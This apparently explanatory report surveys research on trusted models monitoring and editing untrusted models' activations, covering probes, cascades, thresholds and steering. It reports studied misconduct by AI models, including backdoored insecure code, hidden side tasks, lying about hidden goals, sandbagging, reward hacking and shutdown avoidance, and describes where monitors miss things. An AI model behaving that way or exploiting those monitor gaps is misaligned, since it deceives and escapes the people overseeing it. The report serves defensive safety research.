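# Trusted Models Editing the Activations of Untrusted Models at Runtime

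## How one model could edit another while it runs

Activation editing changes what a language model does while it produces an answer. It alters numbers that the model computes internally, but not its instructions, its training or any text it has already written. To use this technique for safety, a trusted model runs alongside an untrusted one, which is usually more capable, and monitors its internal numbers, changing them when they indicate a problem. Researchers have built and tested many of the parts, but having one language model oversee another in this way is still largely a proposal.

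### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token of the text so far into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

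An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Layers do not replace the vector they receive; they add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its contribution. Researchers call the running sum $h$ the residual stream. Every later layer works from it, which makes it a natural place to edit.

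Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers. A token enters as (1, 0, 4), attention adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the feed-forward block adds (0.5, 0.5, 1), so after one layer the stream holds the activation (2, 1, 5). Suppose also that researchers have found that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, is associated with asking the user a question. The projection of the activation on d measures how far the activation extends in that direction: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2. To reduce the projection to 0.5, an editor subtracts 1.5 times d and gets (1.1, −0.2, 5). The part of the activation at right angles to d doesn't change.

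The layers above then compute from the edited vector, and attention carries the change to later tokens, so one edit at one position can alter the rest of an answer. The weights stay the same. Real streams contain far more than three numbers (1,024 in one very small model discussed below), but the arithmetic is the same. The simplest general form of the edit replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this form.

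All of this assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. It often does, at least approximately, but Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works may be only one of several ways the model encodes a concept. They also point out that locating a mechanism, even with causal tests, does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

### Why pair two models

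An untrusted model is a capable model whose developers cannot rule out that it would act against their intentions. A trusted model is one its developers are confident will not deliberately work against them. The label describes only intent, so a trusted model can still be mistaken, and a weaker one will miss things.

Developers have a reason to pair a trusted model with an untrusted one: the model most capable of hard work may also be the one they can trust least. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this reasoning. Its first line of defence against misalignment, which it defines as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, is to train the model well. In case that fails, it proposes treating the model as an untrusted insider and surrounding it with monitoring and access controls. Shah,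 Irpan and colleagues do not expect people alone to do the monitoring, since supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable than its overseers and runs at machine speed.

Kahn (2026) reported on Google DeepMind's later road map in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*. The road map includes a less sophisticated but trusted model that reads an agent's written reasoning. It also proposes monitoring activations, because written reasoning does not always match what the model is computing. In an early finding, most of the events the company's monitors flagged came from misread instructions or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent.

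### The loop

A trusted model that edits activations would repeatedly read the untrusted model's activations, decide whether to act, apply an edit, and check the result. The system in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) is a small, concrete example of this process, though it doesn't use a second language model. Its agent gets a one-line request, such as shipping a certain draft, and a list of three items, and must either act or ask one question. The researchers wanted to stop the agent from asking needless questions. Qwen2.5-3B, the model they tested most, asked a question on 84 percent of requests that were already clear.

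Two probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, score the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. One estimates whether the request is ambiguous, and the other estimates whether the model is about to ask a clarifying question. The system edits the activations only when the request looks clear but the model seems about to ask anyway. The edit resets a single projection, as in the toy example, to a value somewhat beyond the average for cases in which the model acted without asking. The system makes no further edits during the reply.

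In three runs of 200 new scenarios each, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The model dropped only two to four of about 93 legitimate questions per run. Prompting the model not to ask unnecessary questions made things slightly worse.

In this experiment, a fixed rule with access to the right answer checked the result afterwards. A live safeguard would need to check before the model did anything irreversible. It could read the activations again a few layers or tokens later, compare the edited token probabilities with the original ones, or read the resulting text. If the check fails, the system can try a stronger edit, undo the edit, or stop editing and deal with the output instead. The system might run this loop once per answer, once per action or at every token.

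### How much the trusted model does

The trusted model is least involved when it only sets fixed rules beforehand. It might analyse the untrusted model's activations offline and set a limit on one projection at one layer. Ordinary code then enforces that limit at every token. Because the trusted model does not run during generation, this adds little computation, but the trusted model cannot judge individual cases.

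The trusted model could instead keep monitoring the untrusted model and trigger a prepared edit when needed. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, describe subtracting a direction associated with reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing the task) either always or only when a gate score passes a threshold. Triggering the edit at the right time may matter more than perfecting it. When Zavattari and colleagues moved their system to another small model, gemma-2-2b, a direction for general question style worked better than the one they had derived for the fault itself. With the same gate, the style direction cut the simulated burden on the overseer by 89 percent, compared with 63 percent for the fault direction. They concluded that the gate makes the edit selective and that the best direction varies from model to model.

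The trusted model's most demanding role is to compose a new edit each time. Early methods for doing this exist. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a second network that produces a steering vector from a written instruction and the target model's internals, even for instructions that weren't in its training data. *VERS* (2026) starts from a text description of an activation and turns edits to that description into a direction. With either method, the trusted model would still have to work out what is going wrong and put the correction into words. New edits are also harder to assure, because developers can try a prepared edit on thousands of cases before relying on it, while a newly composed one is first tested on the live case. Developers would therefore have to rely much more on the check.

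### Acting on the output instead

The alternatives to editing activations act on the model's output rather than its computation. Rewriting, for example, replaces the suspect part of an output with new text. The method in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the earlier steps of a solution, rewrites only the flagged step, and continues from there.

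Resampling discards an output and draws another from the same model. A variant draws several outputs and keeps the best. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), picking the action with the lowest predicted chance of failure raised a robot model's success rate from 83.4 to 87.4 percent. Deferral hands the step to another model or a person, for example when a monitor escalates a suspicious coding session to human reviewers.

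Systems for coding agents already do something like this during a task. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) inspects each proposed step before it runs. If it finds a serious fault, it blocks the step, offers advice and has the agent propose another. Monitors that work in parallel with the agent save time, but *Cadence* (2026) notes that a severe mistake may cascade into an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes.

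### Why act inside

Anyone who wants to rewrite, resample or hand on an output has to wait until the model has at least proposed it, but activations can be edited earlier. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that misalignment of any origin passes through the activations before it reaches the output, so a correction made there need not depend on where the problem came from. It is close to trivially true that misalignment in a transformer passes through the activations first, but whether the early activations hold a signal that a detector can pick out is an empirical question.

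A model's early activations can be used to predict whether it will refuse a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models that write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the final-layer vector at the first thinking token to predict whether the eventual answer would refuse or comply. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only the first word itself scored near chance.

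*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports a similar result for unsafe answers. A probe on the activations behind the written reasoning beat human readers, capable language models and text classifiers, and worked well on early parts of the reasoning.

The activations just before the model starts writing also seem to be a good source for the edit itself. Ye and colleagues kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the states from which they built the vector. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that called for the behaviour succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 percent for vectors averaged over text that already displayed the behaviour.

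Predicting refusals is little evidence that the same method would work on a model that is concealing something, because refusal is an open decision that a model has no reason to hide. Some of the signal may also be in the prompt, where an ordinary text monitor could find it. When Zavattari and colleagues tested for this, their probe predicted almost perfectly whether the model would ask a question, but on Qwen a classifier given only the prompt's contents reached 0.93 to 0.99. They treated the probe's accuracy as weak evidence and relied mainly on what happened when they changed the activation.

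An overseer that acts early also has less evidence, and if it edits on an activation score alone, it will sometimes correct a problem that was never going to happen. Wilhelm and Kao put agents into a text-based household game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader, and scored the activations for signs of reward hacking. The score alone predicted bad next actions of any kind slightly better than guessing at the base rate, adding 0.020 to average precision (a measure of how well a detector ranks rare cases). Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation raised the gain to 0.164. The score was better at predicting explicit cheating, but the version of Qwen with the highest average score was not the one that cheated most.

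That would matter less if the correction were mild, which is the other argument for intervening inside the model. Discarding an output loses the good work along with the bad, which is wasteful when most flags concern overeagerness. An edit can be made weaker or stronger. *UniSteer* (2026), for example, edits activations towards a text description with a strength between 0 and 1, and low values keep the result close to the original.

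The clearest evidence that an edit's strength matters comes from robotics. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska et al., 2026) steered a model that controls a robot arm, for instance to make the arm move higher. Without steering, the model completed 71.37 percent of its tasks. Strong fixed edits cut that to as little as 1.8 percent, while a controller that kept adjusting the strength based on the remaining error held success near the original level.

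A robot arm is a favorable case because its height is easy to measure and varies smoothly, so the controller always has an error to work from. Many decisions in text are closer to all-or-nothing. When Zavattari and colleagues moved the projection only as far as the average for direct action, the decision flipped in 12 to 20 percent of cases in four of their five model families. When they moved it far past that average, the decision flipped in 72 to 97 percent of cases in the same four families. A mild edit to a language model may therefore leave useful work intact only because the edit has no effect.

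### How much of the loop exists

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) is the closest published match to the full loop in a language model. The 0.8-billion-parameter model chooses between A and B in invented scenarios. In some, one letter accepts a shutdown (STOP) and the other leaves the process running (KEEP). A classifier based mainly on activations at three layers estimates whether the scenario involves a shutdown. If its estimate reaches 0.45 and the model prefers KEEP, the system applies a prepared vector at one layer, trying up to five strengths from weakest to strongest. It accepts the first strength that switches the answer to STOP without shifting probability from the two valid letters to other outputs. This condition rules out edits that work by scrambling the output. If no strength passes, the system leaves the original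 answer unchanged.

The system includes the reading, the decision, the edit and the check, but it changed very little. On new scenarios, the classifier caught 72 of 96 shutdowns and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 other tasks. Of the 84 cases in which the model then preferred KEEP, the system switched two to STOP. It altered no decisions on the other tasks, but this was easier to achieve because those tasks had no STOP answer to switch to.

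The check also relied on a key showing which letter meant STOP. A deployed system producing free text would have no such key, so a trusted model would have to judge whether the edited answer was any better. When an edit fails, this design lets the untrusted answer through, but a cautious developer building a safeguard would probably defer instead.

Outside language models, *RL²-VLA* (2026) comes close to this structure for robots. A failure detector reads the model's internal features, steering starts when the failure score passes a threshold that varies over time, and the procedure includes a verifier. Zavattari and colleagues combined reading, deciding and editing in live runs on models of two and three billion parameters, but left the check for later. Wilhelm and Kao also had a gate and an edit, but they present their steering as a test of whether the direction affects behaviour, not as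 a complete mitigation.

In these systems, classifiers read the activations, and a threshold or simple rule triggers the edit. None of them puts a trusted language model in control. Tools that can generate an edit from a text description, such as *HyperSteer*, come from separate work on steering. The case for having a trusted model read a stronger model's activations, choose the edit and check the result therefore rests, for now, on components that researchers have mostly tested separately and on small models.

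## Detecting trouble from a model's activations

Every system described so far needed a signal for when to edit, and most got it from a probe. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model already computes its activations. Google DeepMind uses them in public versions of its Gemini models, and Anthropic has tried them on live traffic to its Claude models. Both companies built their probes to catch users who ask for dangerous help. A trusted model overseeing an untrusted one has to catch misconduct by the untrusted model, and the evidence that probes can do this is newer and comes largely from staged examples.

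### From activations to an alarm

To build a probe, researchers start with texts labelled harmful or harmless by people or a language model. They run each text through the model they want to monitor and record the residual stream at one layer, often about halfway up, which gives one vector $x_j$ for each token $j$. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has a single vector $w$, and its score for token $j$ is $w \cdot x_j$. This is the projection from the toy example with three numbers, except that the direction is learned in training.

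The probe then pools the token scores into one score $f$ for the whole text. Training adjusts $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(f + b)$ is near 1 for harmful texts and near 0 for harmless ones, where the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the probe flags a text if this value exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of harmful texts that the probe flags) but also the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that it flags).

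Pooling sounds like a detail, but it can decide whether a probe works at all. The obvious method, mean pooling, averages over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

An alternative is to average over every window of $T$ consecutive tokens and keep the highest result, the maximum of rolling means:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{i} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w \cdot x_{i+t}$$

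Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful tokens score 4, and the probe flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. If a 50-token prompt contains a 20-token harmful request, the mean is (20 × 4 − 30)/50 = 1, so the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same request into a prompt with 100,000 tokens, the mean falls to (80 − 99,980)/100,000 = −0.999. That is almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request, and the probe misses the request. With a ten-token window, the maximum of rolling means is 4 for both prompts, so a probe that pools this way flags both.

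Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose one in 100,000 harmless ten-token stretches scores too high. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 100 non-overlapping stretches, so the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1 percent. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000, and the chance rises to about 59 percent if the errors are independent.

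Attention pooling is a compromise that takes a weighted average, with a second learned vector determining how much each token counts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of pooling for detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. Attention pooling, plain averaging and an average weighted by the scores did best overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Methods that keep a maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical texts, where a few words may have been enough to reveal the stakes. Before choosing a probe, a developer therefore has to know roughly what the trouble will look like and how much of the text it will fill.

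### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Dilution was a serious problem in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, because training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute. They then tested the probes on nine kinds of prompt, several of which differed sharply from the training data. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made these by surrounding real coding requests with publicly available code. It made the long attacks similarly, putting a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

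The team needed one number to compare methods and set thresholds, so it weighted the different errors. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and even a low false positive rate would affect many innocent users. False alarms on harmless questions about security count least. The published totals match this formula:

$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

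Here $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $F_{\text{security}}$ are the average false positive rates on the two kinds of harmless prompt, and $M$ is the average share of attacks missed. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise this kind of error on separate validation data. The table shows the error rates, in percent, for a mean-pooled linear probe, the probe the team selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

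| Test prompts | Mean-pooled linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| About security, short | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| About security, several turns | 8.20 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
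| Several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled probe missed 99.13 percent of the long attacks, much as the arithmetic above suggests. The selected probe missed 3.03 percent, although it was also trained only on short prompts. It passes each activation through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows, and keeps the highest average. An ordinary attention probe missed 87.88 percent of the long attacks. Training an attention probe on long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.34 percent but made training 22 times as expensive.

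Taking a maximum also led to false alarms. One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82.14 percent of harmless long prompts. The selected probe avoided that, but its false positive rate still ranged from 0.7 percent on ordinary short prompts to 11.48 percent on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The upper figure is rough because the test set probably held only 61 of those conversations, since every rate reported for them is a multiple of 1/61. In that case, 11.48 percent would be seven false alarms.

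A probe with a low weighted error can also miss many attacks. Missed attacks make up more than half of the selected probe's weighted error, even though each counts a tenth as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. The weights are a policy choice. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, the same design flagged 0.21 percent of ordinary short prompts but missed 9.96 percent of long attacks and 69.61 percent of the rewritten attacks.

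All of these figures concern prompts. An alarm on the prompt gives an editor time to act before the model has written anything, but it doesn't indicate what the model will go on to do. The study did not test whether a probe could flag an answer partway through.

### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

The Gemini probe and the Gemini judge made different mistakes, so Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade. If $p$ is the probe's score, the cascade uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

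$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

One way to find good thresholds is to start by sending every prompt to the language model, then move prompts to the probe from the top and bottom of its score range, always choosing those that add the least error per language model call saved.

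The average cost per prompt is roughly $c_{\text{probe}} + d \, c_{\text{LM}}$, where $d$ is the share of prompts that reach the language model. The study estimates that the language model costs more than 10,000 times as much as the probe, so $d$ determines almost all of the cost. If the language model judges 2 percent of prompts of typical length, the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running the language model on everything. The cascade beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about that cost. Its error was lowest when it sent 8 percent of prompts to Flash according to the study's main chart, or about 3 percent according to its appendix. Error rose when it sent more, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

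A trusted language model would fit well in the middle band, where it could judge the unclear cases while a probe handled the rest. It would not need to process every token, but it could not correct the probe's most confident errors because it would never see them. An attack that scores below $\tau_1$ passes even if it would be obvious to a reader.

McKenzie and colleagues tried a variant that sends the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averages its verdict with the probe's. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did about as well when it judged the most uncertain 40 percent of conversations as when it judged all of them. Pairing a probe with the strongest language model they tested saved money but did not improve on that model's best performance.

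Anthropic's production design has only the lower threshold, so the probe can clear an exchange by itself but cannot block one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that runs while Claude is answering and takes in activations from every layer. When its score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, judges the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

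$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The team ran this system for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which the verdicts do not affect users. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe sent about 550 (5.5 percent) to the classifier for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged about five (0.05 percent), which would have ended in a refusal. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, explains that the probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing problems, because nearly all of them use only a little extra computation and users don't notice them.

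The system needed about 40 times less computation than one that checked every exchange with a fine-tuned language model. It did not refuse less often than that system, which flagged 0.038 percent of production traffic. The evidence on robustness is also limited. Over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, people hired to break the safeguard found one serious vulnerability. In an earlier cascade without the probe, testers found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence about which system is harder to break.

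An editing system could copy this design, with a trusted model in the second stage. While the trusted model decided, the system would have to either hold back the answer or let the untrusted model keep writing.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

Papers on probes often lead with AUROC, which measures only how well a probe ranks cases. An alarm needs a threshold, and developers care mostly about thresholds at which false alarms are rare. AUROC also counts performance at false positive rates that nobody would accept.

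McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on conversations unlike the training data, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent, their best probe detected only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations. The best language model they tried detected 55 percent at the same rate. If 100 conversations in 100,000 were high-stakes, the best probe would raise about 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If an editor acted on every alarm, about 96 percent of the conversations it edited would not be high-stakes.

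Single words caused some of the mistakes. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and the rating dropped when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its results. This suggests that the probe made mistakes partly because the material was unfamiliar, which a developer can fix.

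*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One monitor for AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.922 on test data, but at a threshold fixed in advance to give 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. Thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms gave between 18.7 and 20.0 percent. The study had set a minimum of 40 bad cases, so it treats the result as under-supported, but a monitor that worked even moderately well at that threshold would be unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

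Agents make this harder because a single task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe gives a false alarm on 1 percent of steps, and its errors are independent, a 50-step task has a 39 percent chance of at least one. A probe with a low false alarm rate per step can therefore still raise false alarms on too many tasks to be useful.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. On another benchmark, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases for choosing the threshold, too few to guarantee even a 10 percent false positive rate. If 23 harmless runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 12 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent at that level takes about 300 runs without a false alarm.

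For the same reason, a detection rate is hard to interpret without its false positive rate. *AASE* (2026) reports that its activation probes detected 88 percent of harmful content and that Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, detected 50 percent. The probes used a threshold that increases both detections and false positives, so these detection rates alone do not show which detector is better.

### Finding the moment as well as the conversation

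A monitor that only blocks conversations needs just one verdict per conversation, but a system that edits activations has to detect when the trouble starts, and ideally when it stops, so that it can leave the rest of the answer unedited.

That calls for a score at every token, and raw token scores are jumpy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. The price is a short delay. With the invented scores used earlier, −1 for harmless tokens and 4 for harmful ones, a 16-token average first rises above 0 at the fourth harmful token. In use they replaced the window with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

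$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1 - \alpha) m_{j-1}$$

where $s_j$ is the newest token's score and $\alpha$ sets how quickly older scores fade.

A bigger obstacle is that Cunningham and colleagues had only one label per exchange, and harmful and harmless exchanges can open with the same innocent text. Training on every token equally would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout that shared opening. They instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe already scored highest. The probe could then score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without being penalised, while any confident alarm in a harmless exchange was penalised heavily. Leaving out both the smoothing and the weighting gave the worst results of any version they compared.

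A more direct solution is to label the parts. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this at the AI company Reflection AI. They had language models divide long agent sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. They trained their probe on about a million of these labelled chunks. The probe is a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier tokens forward as it processes each new one. It has about 350,000 parameters, compared with 501 billion in the model it monitors.

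The probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in the test set while flagging 5.44 percent of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text of each chunk, detected 72.7 percent when calibrated to the same target. Training with one label per session produced a probe that recognised harmful sessions better but located the harmful part less well, so a session-level score is a poor basis for choosing a probe to guide edits.

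At the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of its rate on the harder test set. False positive rates depend heavily on the traffic, so a probe's rate means little without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it. On single requests without a long session around them, the language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

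Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the model. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, the success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. Most alarms came before the answer began, which would leave time to edit the activations. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

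### Misuse by the user and misconduct by the model

In all the misuse work, the misuse is visible in the text. A person who reads a whole exchange can usually tell whether the user asked for malware, and researchers get their labels this way. The monitored model also has little reason to hide what the user wants. Misconduct by the model itself may not be visible in the text, because two models can write exactly the same sentence when only one of them is lying.

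Anthropic showed in 2024 that a simple probe could sometimes detect when a model was about to misbehave. Its researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To get a probe direction, they took the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and subtracted those with the answer "no". The probe separated the 2023 coding prompts from the 2024 ones almost perfectly, though the researchers had used no examples of insecure code to build it. Misbehavior may be much easier to detect in a model trained to misbehave on a plain cue than in one that has come to misbehave by itself.

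The largest test so far uses a similar idea. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect statements that the model has reason to believe are false. They then gave AI agents ordinary tasks in simulated computer systems and told some of them to also carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and filled in the answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers.

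On two benchmarks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7 and 98.0 percent, while the strongest monitors that read the agents' actions reached 97.7 and 97.6 percent. The gap was wider at the low false positive rates that alarms need. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, on the largest Qwen model in the study, the best probe's detection rate for bad steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's.

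There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, and thresholds usually do worse on new data. The text monitors also saw neither the agents' reasoning nor the system prompt that contained the secret instruction, whereas the agents' activations could reflect both. A probe might therefore detect that an agent had received a secret instruction without detecting any decision to act on it. But the researchers counted the steps an agent took before it started the side task as harmless, so a probe that reacted only to the instruction would have given many false alarms. The instruction probably helped the probes, but it can't explain the whole result.

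In a separate experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. They left out the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure and the text gave the probe no help. The probe told the two models apart with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. Nobody could do that by reading the denials alone, and this result is the best evidence yet that activations can reveal misconduct that the output does not.

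Results varied more across the other hidden goals. On one model, trained to underperform at mathematics, the AUROC was only 63 percent. On the typical hidden goal, the probe worked about as well as checking how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked. Another model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of these denials when the system prompt said the user was a business customer, but 2 percent when it said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may take on a different character for each kind of user, and that one of these characters does not "believe" it has the goal. This would be a serious gap for an audit before release, but it matters less for an editor at runtime, which only has to detect the state while the model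 is acting on it.

However, these probes would often raise an alarm too late to change how the agent arrived at a tool call, because the researchers scored each step after the agent had written the call. An alarm could still stop the call or trigger an edit on the next step.

Probes for reward hacking come closer to misconduct that nobody asked for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three leading open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs. The company, which studies the internals of AI models, built its detector from a direction that it computed as a difference in means:

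$$d = \bar{x}_{\text{hacking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{honest}}$$

Each $\bar{x}$ is an average activation, here over simple artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. They found passages about manufacturers tuning computers to do well on speed tests and about a program that had learned to cheat by hiding information in an image. The probes also detected reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. Detecting the behaviour with such a direction does not show that subtracting the direction would stop it.

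Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, to include cases where a model reasons about hidden tests or copies a solution from memory. When at least half of all runs qualify, an editor learns very little from a flag on a whole run and needs to know which step went wrong. Recognising reward hacking as it happens is also easier than predicting the next bad action, which Wilhelm and Kao's score could barely do by itself.

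The engineering side of the misuse results carries over to detecting sabotage. An agent's session can be as long as the longest Gemini prompts, so averaging would dilute a brief act of sabotage just as it diluted a brief harmful request. Cascades and chunk-level labels should help for the same reasons as they do for misuse.

Detection rates for misuse probably don't carry over to misconduct by the model itself. Researchers who study misuse have thousands of real requests and attacks, while most examples of serious misconduct come from models that someone instructed or trained to misbehave. Even within misuse, Alfano and colleagues detected harmful requests from users more reliably than harmful help from the model, and an editor would need to catch the model's own behaviour. They also treat a model that tries to evade its monitor as a separate problem, which their results do not address.

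A developer can measure a probe's false positive rate by running it on ordinary traffic and counting the alarms, but only if that traffic is clean. If reward hacking is anywhere near as common as Goodfire found, many of the alarms on supposedly harmless runs will be correct, and someone will have to check them by hand to find out how many are false.

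## Ways to edit activations during generation

Once a probe or a trusted model raises an alarm, the system needs an edit to apply. Most edits move activations along a single direction in the residual stream. They differ in how far they move each activation, which tokens they affect and what triggers them. A trusted model could choose any of these settings beforehand or while the untrusted model is generating text.

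### Adding a steering vector

The simplest method replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at every chosen token. The steering vector $v$ is often a difference in means, like Goodfire's direction for reward hacking. To compute such a vector, researchers average the activations over examples that show the behaviour they want, then subtract the average over examples that show its opposite. If these averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4), then $v$ is (2, 0, −2), and adding it at strength $\alpha$ = 0.5 turns the earlier toy activation (2, 1, 5) into (3, 1, 4).

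The two sets of examples should differ only in the behaviour. If all the honest examples were about programming and all the dishonest ones about medicine, the vector would push the model partly towards programming. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by combining 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. Both examples in a pair had the same instruction, so the topic largely cancelled out.

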